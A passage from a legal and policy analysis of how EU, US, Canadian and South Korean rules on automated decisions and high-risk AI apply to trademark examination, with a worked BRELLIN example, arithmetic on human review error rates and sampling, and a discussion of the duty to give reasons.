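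Another entry covers AI that helps judicial authorities research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The EUIPO's Boards of Appeal do this kind of work and resemble a court in several ways. However, the draft excludes bodies that decide cases but are not equivalent to courts, such as data protection and competition authorities, and the boards probably belong in that group. If so, a research tool that is high-risk when a judge uses it to hear an appeal from the boards would be unregulated when a board member uses it.

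A trademark office can still come under the Act through the software it uses to manage staff. Annex III includes systems that evaluate workers' performance or assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. A program that sends files to whichever examiner is free would not fit that description. A program that sends the hard files to the examiners who have worked fastest probably would, as would one that grades examiners for their annual appraisal. Oddly, this makes software that scores examiners high-risk even though software that scores BRELLIN is not.

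Legislators noticed the gap for licences in general but did not close it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. One of its recitals warns that bias in tools that score applications for "public permits or licences" can restrict rights or keep some groups from public services, but it gives these tools as an example of AI systems that are not high-risk. The amendment allows suppliers and users of such tools to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions, but expressly creates no duty to look for it.

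### How the AI Act treats systems on the list

For a listed use, adding a human reviewer does not remove the high-risk label. The European Commission treats the system's intended purpose as the only thing that matters at this stage, and treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the label. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or puts it on the market, can then claim an exemption if the system only does one of four things:

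1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
3. It looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching.

No exemption is available if the system profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability, health or behaviour.

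In the draft's examples, a chatbot that tells a benefits official an applicant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk, even though the official remains responsible for the decision. Scoring and ranking generally don't count as narrow procedural tasks. If Annex III did cover trademarks, a tool that sorted bread into Class 30 might qualify for an exemption, but a tool that gave BRELLIN a conflict score would not.

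High-risk status brings duties for both the provider and the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. Under Article 26, the deployer must:

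- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out
- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell individuals when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them

Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database and, under Article 27, assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems.

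Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national regulators weren't ready, so the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The exception for older systems also covers identical copies sold later. An office could therefore buy an examiner-grading tool in 2029 and use it for months without meeting the high-risk rules, if the supplier had sold an identical one before December 2027.

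Article 4 requires every office that uses AI, whatever the purpose, to take measures that support the development of AI literacy among its staff. Until July 2026 it required organisations to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee any particular level. An office that gives its examiners a short course on the limits of the search tool would probably comply.

### The American "principal basis" test

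Vought's M-25-21 memorandum, which applies to the USPTO, classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. The memorandum does not define "principal basis", but it states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The USPTO therefore can't avoid the category just by having an examining attorney sign the decision.

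The test is also wider than Article 22 because most of it covers an "individual or entity", so an incorporated bakery counts as much as a baker who trades in her own name. But the definition covers only AI and leaves out software that follows only rules written by people. A program that refused every mark one letter different from an earlier one would therefore fall outside the test.

It is harder to say whether a trademark refusal affects one of the listed interests, which include civil rights, privacy, access to credit, employment "and other programs", and access to critical government resources or services. Registration is useful but hard to call critical, because American trademark rights come from use. "Other programs" might cover it, although the phrase follows a list of things most people can't do without. Elsewhere the memorandum summarises the same test as an effect on "rights or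 safety", which a refusal would easily meet. An agency could defend either answer for BRELLIN.

Vought also listed fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for what the agency does. Trademark registration isn't among them, but three categories come close to work that the USPTO does or has considered automating:

- **Detecting fraudulent use of government services.** This seems to cover the system for flagging high-risk applications that the office asked vendors about.
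- **Performance management of federal employees.** The office also wanted software to track whether examining attorneys resolve each item on a checklist. The category would apply if managers based appraisals on those records.
- **Translation that directly informs an agency decision.** Examining attorneys often translate foreign words before deciding whether they describe the goods. If a bakery applied for PAIN FRAIS, French for "fresh bread", an automatic translation could decide the case.

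The EU and the United States classify fraud detection software differently. In the EU, software that flags possible fraud in benefit claims is high-risk, but software that flags possible fraud in trademark filings is not on any list. In the United States, both would probably fall under the same presumption of high impact. An official who thinks a presumed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons.

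### Minimum practices, pilots and waivers

For every high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world results.
2. Complete an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not develop the system review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects, with periodic human review.
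4. Train the people who operate the system and assess whether they can interpret its output.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected individuals timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal.
7. Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the system.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. The practice on appeals mentions only "individuals", although the definition of high-impact AI also covers entities. This probably makes little difference at the USPTO, because companies can already appeal a refusal there and the memorandum lets agencies adapt an existing process.

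A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the Chief AI Officer certifies it, and the agency tracks it centrally. The agency must also let people who deal with the AI opt in or out when possible, and must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption is sensible, because an office can't learn how a conflict score performs without trying it. But the memorandum sets no maximum length or number of cases for a pilot. One that covered 5% of new applications for a year could affect tens of thousands of businesses.

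The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, must confirm each waiver every year and must report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and its justification.

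An applicant can't enforce these duties directly. According to Vought, the memorandum governs only the agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. If the USPTO wrongly decided that a conflict score was not high-impact, the bakery could appeal the refusal, but it could not demand the missing impact assessment under the memorandum.

### Canada's points system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to score a system rather than apply a yes-or-no test. It covers systems that make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client, which can be a business. Because it includes assessments, it applies to much decision support as well as full automation. Before using such a system, the department must complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The system gets risk points if, for example,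 the decision's effects are hard to reverse, and mitigation points if, for example, the department tests the data for bias.

The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, give the raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it can reduce the raw score by 15%. The result determines the impact level:

| Final score | Level | Typical effect of the decision |
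|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none, brief and reversible |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible |
| 51–75% | III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible |

In an invented example, Canada's trademark office assesses a system that would refuse applications automatically, and the office's answers produce a raw score of 55%. If the office earned 85% of the mitigation points, the score would fall by 15% to 46.75% (55% × 0.85), which is Level II. If it earned only 78%, the score would stay at 55%, which is Level III.

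The directive lets a system decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. In this example, seven percentage points of mitigation therefore determine whether a person must decide on BRELLIN. The reduction has this effect only for raw scores between 51% and about 59%, but an office near the threshold has an obvious reason to recheck its answers. From Level II upwards, the office must also have an expert review the system, which gives an outsider a chance to question those answers.

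If only the registrar may decide, as Canadian officials maintain, then even at Level I a trademark refusal would still need a person, because a low score doesn't create a legal power to automate.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, classes an AI system as "high-impact" if it operates in a listed area and may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights. One listed area is decision-making by public bodies that affects the public, such as checking whether people qualify for a public service.

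Trademark examination fits that description better than it fits anything in the EU's annex. A public body makes the decision, and the Korean constitution protects property as a fundamental right. It is harder to show that refusing a new mark "significantly" affects that right, because the bakery doesn't yet have a right to the mark. Cancelling an established registration would be a stronger case.

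A business that provides high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records. The provider must consider in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm its conclusion. Asking is useful in borderline cases like this one, because an office would otherwise find out only after a dispute.

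### Three systems and six tests

The following table applies each test to three ways of handling BRELLIN. In the first, AI puts the bread in Class 30 and nobody checks that classification before others use it. In the second, AI produces a conflict score and an examiner follows it. In the third, AI refuses the application on its own. The table assumes that the baker trades in her own name and that the office can refuse a mark because of an earlier one. It does not cover whether trademark law allows the automation.

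| Test | Automatic classification | Conflict score that an examiner follows | Automatic refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and its counterpart for EU bodies | Probably not. The label alone has no significant effect | Possibly, if the examiner draws strongly on the score | Yes. Unlawful without a law that authorises it and adds safeguards |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Probably not | Only if the examiner's involvement is not meaningful | Yes. Allowed with safeguards |
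| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| US M-25-21 | Unlikely. The label is not a principal basis for refusal | Arguable | Arguable. The output is plainly the basis, but registration may not be a listed interest |
| Canada's directive | Perhaps covered, at Level I | Covered, probably at Level I or II | Covered, probably at Level II or III |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Unlikely | Arguable, if the effect on rights is significant | Arguable, for the same reason |

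If the baker formed a company, the answers in the first two rows would all become "no", and the other rows would not change. Even a fully automatic refusal brings no high-risk duties under the AI Act. An EU company refused this way would have to rely on trademark law and general administrative law. Canada's directive gives the most dependable coverage, because it applies to administrative decisions and then adjusts the duties to the risk.

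### Defining a system out of scope

Every threshold gives an office a way to avoid the duties. The office can avoid Article 22 by having an examiner click "approve", describe a score as one factor among several so that it no longer looks like a principal basis, or answer a questionnaire optimistically. This can happen without bad faith, because the people who classify a system are often the ones who want to use it, and they know that one answer leads to months of extra work.

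American policy adds to this pressure by giving two jobs to one official. Under *Memo 25-21* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the Chief AI Officer must promote the adoption of AI across the agency and set up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact. An expert who understands the systems is well suited to both jobs, but an officer whose success depends on adoption is not a neutral judge of what should slow it down. The required independent review comes only after the agency has accepted that a use is high-impact.

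The EU's draft guidelines address some of the more obvious workarounds. If a benefits office split a system into one module that extracts facts, another that ranks applicants and a third that drafts the decision, the European Commission would assess the three together. It takes the same approach to AI agents that work through linked steps. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system, and regulators can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The July amendments kept the registration duty but cut the information the provider has to supply. These protections make it harder to avoid the rules for a listed use, but they do not cover uses that were never listed.

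Volume could sensibly be part of the threshold, since a small error rate in a busy system affects many people. Thresholds are usually defended as a way to limit the burden of assessment. An office shouldn't need an impact assessment for a spelling checker, and staff who must assess every tool will soon stop doing it carefully. This argument is good for small tools but weaker for a system that handles a large share of an office's work, because the office assesses the system once, not once per application. If an assessment of the USPTO's Class ACT cost $100,000 (an invented figure), that would be 40 cents for each of the tool's first 250,000 applications.

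Offices could also measure how much the conflict score influences examiners. An office might give the same 200 files to two groups of examiners and show the score to only one group. If examiners who can't see the score refuse 50% of the high-scoring applications and those who can see it refuse 80%, the score is changing many decisions, and calling it a minor factor would be hard to defend. Counting how often examiners agree with the score would be less informative, because they may have reached the same correct answer independently. The office should decide before the trial how large a difference makes the score a principal basis, because afterwards it may be tempted to choose a threshold that gives the result it prefers.

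These tests are hardest to apply when a search tool leaves BRELIN off its list, because nobody notices that a system influenced the acceptance of BRELLIN. Vought did include AI that "silently declines to take an action" when explaining how risks arise, and an empty list could even be the principal basis for the acceptance. But the office would recognize this only if it treated an acceptance as a decision that can harm someone, and the person harmed, the owner of BRELIN, isn't the applicant.

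## How officials check automated output, and how well

Nearly all of these laws and policies rely at some point on an official to check the software's output. The check protects the bakery or the owner of BRELIN better when the official catches more of the system's errors and wrongly changes fewer of its correct results. An office can measure both with a fairly simple test, but offices seldom publish the figures.

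### Four ways to arrange the checking

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for human overseers. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Patent and trademark offices use versions of all three, along with the older practice of having a second examiner look at the same file.

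| Design | Who checks | What the checker sees | When, and for how long | What the checker can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | The examiner assigned to the file | The output, and the rest of the file if the examiner opens it | Before the decision takes effect, for as long as workload targets allow | Anything in that file |
| Review of exceptions | An examiner or clerk | Only the files that the system flags or can't settle | Before those files take effect. Nobody spends time on the others | The flagged files |
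| Sampling | A quality reviewer outside the examiner's team | A random selection of finished files | Just before dispatch or months later, for as long as a full examination takes | The sampled file, and the system or guidance for later ones |
| Second independent examination | Another examiner | The application, but not the first result | About as long as the first examination | The result, if the two disagree |

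The European Patent Office (EPO) uses case-by-case approval when it classifies documents. A language model suggests technical classes and gives the classifier a plain-English explanation and supporting passages. In its quality report for 2025, the EPO says this puts examiners in a good position to evaluate the suggestions. The passages help because a classifier can read them and disagree with the suggested class. The explanation is riskier because, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible, and a wrong suggestion can come with an explanation as fluent as a right one.

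The same office began testing AI-drafted minutes of hearings in May 2025. The system records the hearing, transcribes it and drafts the minutes, and the division that held the hearing corrects and approves them. The office deletes the recording once the minutes go out. This protects the speakers' privacy, but a party who later disputes the minutes can't check them against the recording.

Reviewing only the exceptions saves much more time. The EPO Staff Committee's *AI and Quality*, a set of slides by the office's staff representatives, describes AI-autoclose, a procedure in use since June 2024. The system compares the class it suggests with the one assigned by another patent office or an outside classifier. If the two match under certain conditions, the file closes without a final review by one of the EPO's authorised classifiers. The office aimed to complete 90% of classification tasks without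 human classification, up from 46% at the time.

A match is good evidence if the two sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that the outside classifier and the model are each wrong 10% of the time, and that when both are wrong they choose the same wrong class one time in five. They would agree on the right class in 81% of files and on the same wrong class in 0.2%, so about one closed file in 400 would be wrong. But a model that has learned from outside classifiers' past work will repeat some of their mistakes. If it repeats half of them, more than 5% of the closed files will be wrong, and no authorised classifier will see those errors.

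In early 2025, the staff committee polled the employees responsible for classification. Of the 247 who replied, 68% were dissatisfied with the quality of AI-autoclose and 13% were satisfied. This is weak evidence about accuracy, since the committee opposed the procedure and unhappy people are more likely to answer. The remaining 19%, or 47 people, had not known that AI-autoclose existed, so they could hardly have watched for its mistakes.

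The EPO samples files through an audit unit that is independent of the examiners. Its auditors receive randomly chosen files after the examining division and its line manager have finished but before anything leaves the office, so the office can still correct errors. In 2025 the auditors found no problems affecting validity in 94% of the search files they audited and 88.8% of the proposals to grant a patent. About one audited proposal in nine therefore still had such a problem after several people had approved it. Patents are harder to examine than trademarks, and the EPO doesn't attribute these problems to AI, but the figure is a reason not to assume that several layers of human approval catch nearly every error.

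Second examinations are common at the EPO, where three examiners form a division, but they aren't fully independent. Aledo Lopez, the office's chief operating officer, writes in *Searching for prior art in the age of AI* that the examiner always decides which earlier documents to cite, and that the "Active Search Division" checks every search report before it leaves the office. *Will the "Human in the Loop" please stand up?* (Best, 2026), a patent specialist's account of an EPO conference, explains that in an Active Search Division the three examiners work together earlier in the process. Best also notes that the examiner often has a "pre-cooked" list of documents before opening the file.

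A second check is weaker when both examiners work from the same list. If two examiners search separately and each overlooks 20% of conflicting marks, both will miss about 4%, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on a list that leaves out BRELIN, both will miss it. An office can avoid this by having the examiner search first, then running the system and reviewing any marks that only one of them found. This gives up most of the time the system saves, so the office may want to do it only for a sample. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) suggests a related use of AI, to help the USPTO identify inconsistent outcomes among its examining attorneys.

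### What offices tell their staff

On 8 June 2026 the EUIPO published Communication No 1/2026, which replaced its 2023 staff guidelines on generative AI. Kangxin's *EUIPO Updates Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), a summary from an intellectual property firm, reports that staff must check output for factual accuracy, bias, invented content and copyright problems before they use or share it, and that they remain fully responsible for whatever they generate. The rules also distinguish between public, restricted, confidential and secret information, which matters when an employee pastes part of a file into a tool.

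These duties suit a drafted letter, because the employee has a text to check. They would help much less with a list of search results that omits BRELIN, because an examiner could find the omission only by running another search.

New EUIPO staff must complete a course called the AI Driving Licence, which the office introduced in 2025. In slides from that November, the EUIPO (2025) presented the licence as part of a three-level plan: learning and exploration, AI assistance, and AI integration. The office's approach also includes a steering group of top managers.

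In its February 2025 AI policy, the EPO (2025) promises that humans will make final decisions and remain accountable for them. It also promises not to use inaccurate AI output as a defence against liability. This commitment is valuable to applicants, though the office keeps its legal immunities as an international organisation.

The policy's instructions to staff are looser. Users "should" verify AI output independently "wherever possible", which leaves a busy examiner to decide what is possible. They should also never use AI-generated content "without modification" in the office's papers or publications. Someone could comply by changing a few words without checking any facts, and might make a correct text worse. It would be more useful to require staff to record which sources they checked. The policy requires designers to build in effective human oversight only for high-risk systems. Its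 list of these includes systems for uses such as recruitment and exam marking, but not patent examination.

Staff representatives object mainly to the emphasis on the final decision. In *Which strategy is needed for the European Patent Organisation?* (2026), an open letter sent during a long industrial dispute, the EPO Central Staff Committee argues that people lose control if nobody systematically reviews the intermediate steps. The dispute may explain the letter's tone, but the argument is sound, since a person can base the final decision on an incomplete search.

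The two sides also describe automatic notices differently. In its slides, the committee treats the loss of rights for unpaid fees as a decision that the office has already automated, contrary to its policy. The EPO confirms that it now sends most notices that an application is "deemed withdrawn" automatically. Under the European Patent Convention, however, the application lapses by operation of law, and the notice only records the lapse. An applicant who disagrees can ask for a decision, which a person will make. The office therefore keeps its promise, but only for applicants who respond.

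American training requirements also have gaps. The Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act of 2022 provides for training people who buy and manage AI, but not examining attorneys as such. The Vought memorandum requires training only for high-impact uses, which may or may not include a conflict score.

The EPO made its introductory course, the AI Explorer Pass, mandatory and opened the first part to all staff in September 2025. It covers what AI can and can't do and how to use it responsibly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. A trademark examiner would then practise on searches that missed a mark like BRELIN, which teaches more about the tool's weaknesses than a general lecture does.

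### Experiments with people who receive advice

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested researchers' long-standing worry that officials will defer to a computer. In three Dutch experiments, participants received a prediction along with other evidence that contradicted it. They did not follow the prediction more when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the third were civil servants.

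In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. The civil servants in the third did not, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made them more alert. The three experiments are evidence against the idea that people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. They don't show that people catch errors, because someone can trust a wrong algorithm and a wrong expert equally.

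Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. The promise of human oversight can also make a faulty system look acceptable. Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

Limited attention is one explanation for the failures. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. Expertise may not be enough to prevent this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

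Training or selection may still help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares US Military Academy cadets with the general public on identification tasks in which the AI's recommendation was sometimes wrong. After adjusting for other characteristics, the cadets followed wrong recommendations 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The comparison doesn't show which part of being a cadet made the difference. Trademark examiners may not do as well as the cadets, because they work through long queues and see wrong output much less often than participants in an experiment usually do.

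Research on courts points to the opposite problem, which is that people ignore advice. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In one laboratory study from 2019, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. Another, by Green and Chen, found that people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone.

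Several studies of real courts found that officials often overrode algorithms' recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac found in 2024 that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice in sentencing. A trademark office that lets examiners overrule a conflict score should therefore check who benefits, for example whether applicants with lawyers get more favourable overrides than those without.

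A review of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where courts used such tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the overall evidence as weak.

There is less research on officials who use language models. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to American food benefits, cites a randomized trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. This condition matters because caseworkers who need a chatbot's help may not be able to tell whether its answers are accurate.

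None of these studies tested trademark examiners. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight in general is either conceptual argument or controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. An office that wants to know how well its own examiners check automated output will have to test them.

An office can test how well examiners catch errors by mixing 100 files with known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch, then removing the planted errors before any letter goes out. If they catch 50, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The office should also plant correct outputs to see how often examiners wrongly change them. It needs far more of these, because if examiners wrongly change one in 200, a set of 1,000 will produce only about five such changes.

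A field trial can test whether a tool improves decisions at all. *Better Together?* (2025) describes one in American child protection, where workers discussed each family with or without an algorithm's risk scores. The researchers assigned whole households at random, and a family stayed in its group when someone reported it again. A trademark office could randomly assign applicants instead of single applications, because one company often files several related marks and an examiner might remember the score for the first.

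### How many errors remain after a check

Let *e* be the share of files in which the system's output is wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The share of files still wrong after the review is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first part is the share of files with errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the share with errors the reviewer introduced. With invented values of 4% for *e*, 50% for *d* and 0.5% for *w*, the first part is 0.04 × 0.5, or 2%, and the second is 0.96 × 0.005, or 0.48%. The total is 2.48% of files, or 6,200 out of 250,000. Without review there would be 10,000 errors. The reviewers catch 5,000 of these and introduce 1,200 new ones.

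The same review becomes less useful as the system improves:

| System's error rate | Errors in 250,000 files without review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10,000 | 6,200 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 2,488 |
| 0.5% | 1,250 | 1,869 |

When the system is wrong in fewer than about 1% of cases, these reviewers introduce more errors than they catch if they check every file. Checking every file could still be worthwhile if the errors they catch are much more serious than the ones they introduce. The formula gives all errors equal weight, although a missed conflict with BRELIN is worse than an unnecessary change to a design code.

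The reviewers would probably also catch a smaller share of errors as errors became rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in simulated baggage screening. They missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. An examiner is in a similar position when only one draft in a hundred contains an error.

Reviewers need time and authority as well as attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says real oversight requires, among other things, that reviewers know they may override the system, see its limits when they decide, and do not hurt their careers by overriding it when managers measure output. The EPO's staff committee complains that speed remains a prominent criterion in performance assessments, which gives examiners a strong incentive to reuse AI results uncritically. An office could remove some of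 this pressure by giving examiners credit for the time they spend on overrides.

### How many files to sample

Sampling takes much less work than checking every file, but a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If 1% of files are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* files contains no errors is 0.99ⁿ, so an office must sample at least 299 files to have a 95% chance of including an error.

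The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only half, the office needs to audit 598 files. Auditors who repeat the original search with the original tool may catch even fewer, because the tool will miss the same conflicts again. They should use a different search method, at least for the marks that the office accepted.

A system can make errors that a sample misses. If an office checks 299 files and finds no errors, it can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%, but a 1% error rate would mean 2,500 errors in 250,000 files. Detecting a fault that affects one file in a thousand takes a sample of 2,995 files. Estimating an error rate of around 4% to within one percentage point takes about 1,500. If logos and words have different faults, the office needs a sample of this size for each.

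Sampling also corrects very few errors directly. An office that samples 299 files and finds three errors can fix those three, but whether anyone else benefits depends on what it does next. The office should decide beforehand how many errors will make it suspend the tool, and who has the power to suspend it.

### The human baseline

USPTO's *Trademarks exceeds FY 2025 goals* reports that 96.3% of first actions, the examining attorneys' first decisions on applications, met the quality standard in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025. The target was 95.5%. For final decisions, the figure was 98.5%, against a target of 97.0%. These results predate Class ACT and Scout, so they are a useful baseline for comparing later error rates.

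The 3.7% of first actions that fell short cannot be compared directly with the 2.48% in the invented example to show that software with a reviewer does better. A first action can involve a search, a judgment about distinctiveness and a dozen formal requirements, while a classification tool produces a single label. A fair comparison would require the office to apply the same standard to the same kind of file, without telling the quality reviewers which files involved AI.

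The announcement doesn't define the standard or state how many files reviewers read. If they read 1,000, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the result and the target. They would need to have read about 2,100 to be confident that the office had beaten the target.

The figure also doesn't distinguish between a wrongful refusal of BRELLIN, a wrongful acceptance and a minor defect. It doesn't count later events, such as a successful opposition by the owner of BRELIN. Reviewers can judge from the file whether an attorney's reasoning was sound, but the file has no record of a conflict that never appeared in the search results. The office could estimate how often this happens by counting the oppositions and cancellations that succeed because of marks its examiners never found.

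### A person in every decision, or checks afterwards

In *Toward a Non-Dispositive, Human-First Agenda for Public Sector AI*, Ma (2022) makes a strong case for keeping a person in every decision. Ma led the USPTO's work on emerging technology at the time but wrote in a personal capacity. Ma argues that a model trained to separate past acceptances from past refusals finds statistical patterns and does not apply the law, even if it gets 90% of cases right. Ma would let AI do clerical work as long as an expert reviews how it did the work and can step in.

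Part of Ma's argument is now out of date. Ma thought it "fantastical" that an AI system could correctly apply the test for whether an invention amounts to more than an abstract idea, one of the harder tests in patent law. Language models can now set out a legal test, apply it to the facts and cite authority, so an office can no longer reject automation simply because software can't attempt the task. But the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

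Ma's other main argument is that if software alone decided applications, skilled professionals would soon learn what wording gets a favourable result. This argument about manipulation has become stronger now that offices give the public access to search tools. The bakery could try BRELLIN, BRELLYN and BRELYNN until the tool showed no conflict. That is harmless while an examiner still searches independently, and it may even steer the bakery away from a conflict. If the same tool also made the decision, the bakery would only need to find a spelling that the tool handles badly.

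The case for automatic approval starts with the delays applicants face. In *Why the USPTO Should Introduce an Automatic Allowance Option*, Powers (2026) calls getting a patent approved slow and expensive and believes that an automatic option would solve both problems. Trademark applicants wait less, but in fiscal 2025 the USPTO still took an average of 5.6 months to reach a first action and 11.7 months to finish an application. A bakery may put off ordering packaging until its application is finished.

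Checking also costs money. According to CITMA, the EUIPO received 327,000 trademark and design applications in 2025. Spending ten more minutes on each would take 54,500 hours, or about 34 people working 1,600 hours a year. Those people might prevent more errors by spending an hour on each of the 54,500 most doubtful files. The EPO audit results support this argument because many problems remained after several people had approved the work. The earlier arithmetic also supports it because a hurried check of a good system can add errors.

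Another argument for automatic approval is that the owner of BRELIN can still oppose the mark. But if no examiner has looked for conflicts, the office has shifted part of its own job to the owners of earlier marks, some of whom can't afford to do it.

Over the longer term, officials may lose the skill needed to check automated output. The EPO's staff committee argues that only experienced classifiers who review at least 700 files a year can maintain the classification scheme, and that the 10% of work left to people may be too little to retrain the model. Trademark offices could face a similar problem. Auditors learn to recognise doubtful cases by deciding ordinary ones, so an office that automated nearly everything would eventually have few people able to tell whether its system was wrong.

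Checking after the decision is enough for renewals with unchanged details, because errors are easy to identify and reverse. Refusals based on likely confusion with another mark require judgment, so a person should decide them and have time to do more than approve a draft.

Automatic acceptance is the hardest case, because the person it harms may not know about it. An office that wants to try it should first measure how often its tool misses conflicts, and then have examiners repeat the search for a random sample of accepted marks before publication. If the office accepts 20,000 marks a month and samples 299, BRELLIN has a 1.5% chance of being sampled. The sample therefore helps the owner of BRELIN mainly if an examiner finds a similar miss in another file and the office then repeats the search for every mark the same fault could have affected.

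## The duty to explain a decision

An examiner who checks the system's output and refuses BRELLIN still has to tell the bakery why. If software helped with the refusal, the office may owe the bakery three different things:

- notice that it used a system, for example a line in the letter naming the search tool
- an account of how the system works, such as what it compares and how much weight it gives to sound
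- the legal reasons for the refusal, which show why shoppers would probably think that BRELLIN bread and BRELIN cakes come from the same business

Lawyers often call any of these an "explanation", but an office can provide one without the others. It can give full legal reasons without mentioning the software, or describe the software carefully without explaining anything about the bakery's own application. The legal reasons are the most urgent, because a US applicant has only three months to answer them. But without notice that the office used software, the bakery has little reason to suspect a software fault.

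### Reasons in ordinary trademark law

Trademark offices had to give reasons long before they used AI, and the duty doesn't depend on how they reach a decision. Under Article 94 of the EU Trade Mark Regulation, the EUIPO must state the reasons for its decisions and may rely only on reasons or evidence that the parties have had an opportunity to comment on. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration, but it binds EU bodies such as the EUIPO, not national offices. Companies have this right too, so the bakery would keep it if it incorporated, although it would lose its protection under GDPR Article 22.

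The opportunity to comment could matter a good deal when an office uses a model. Suppose the EUIPO's Opposition Division refuses BRELLIN partly because a model gave the two marks a conflict score of 93 out of 100, and neither side saw the score. The bakery could argue that it had no chance to answer evidence the office relied on. The office could reply that the score was part of its deliberations, since EU courts don't require an authority to show the parties its intended conclusion. The bakery has the better argument if the division didn't compare the marks itself.

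In the United States, trademark examiners have a duty under the Lanham Act to give reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act adds to this duty by generally requiring an agency that denies a written application to give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial" (5 U.S.C. 555(e)). A court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or capricious, so the stated grounds must also make sense. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, not on those its lawyers offer later.

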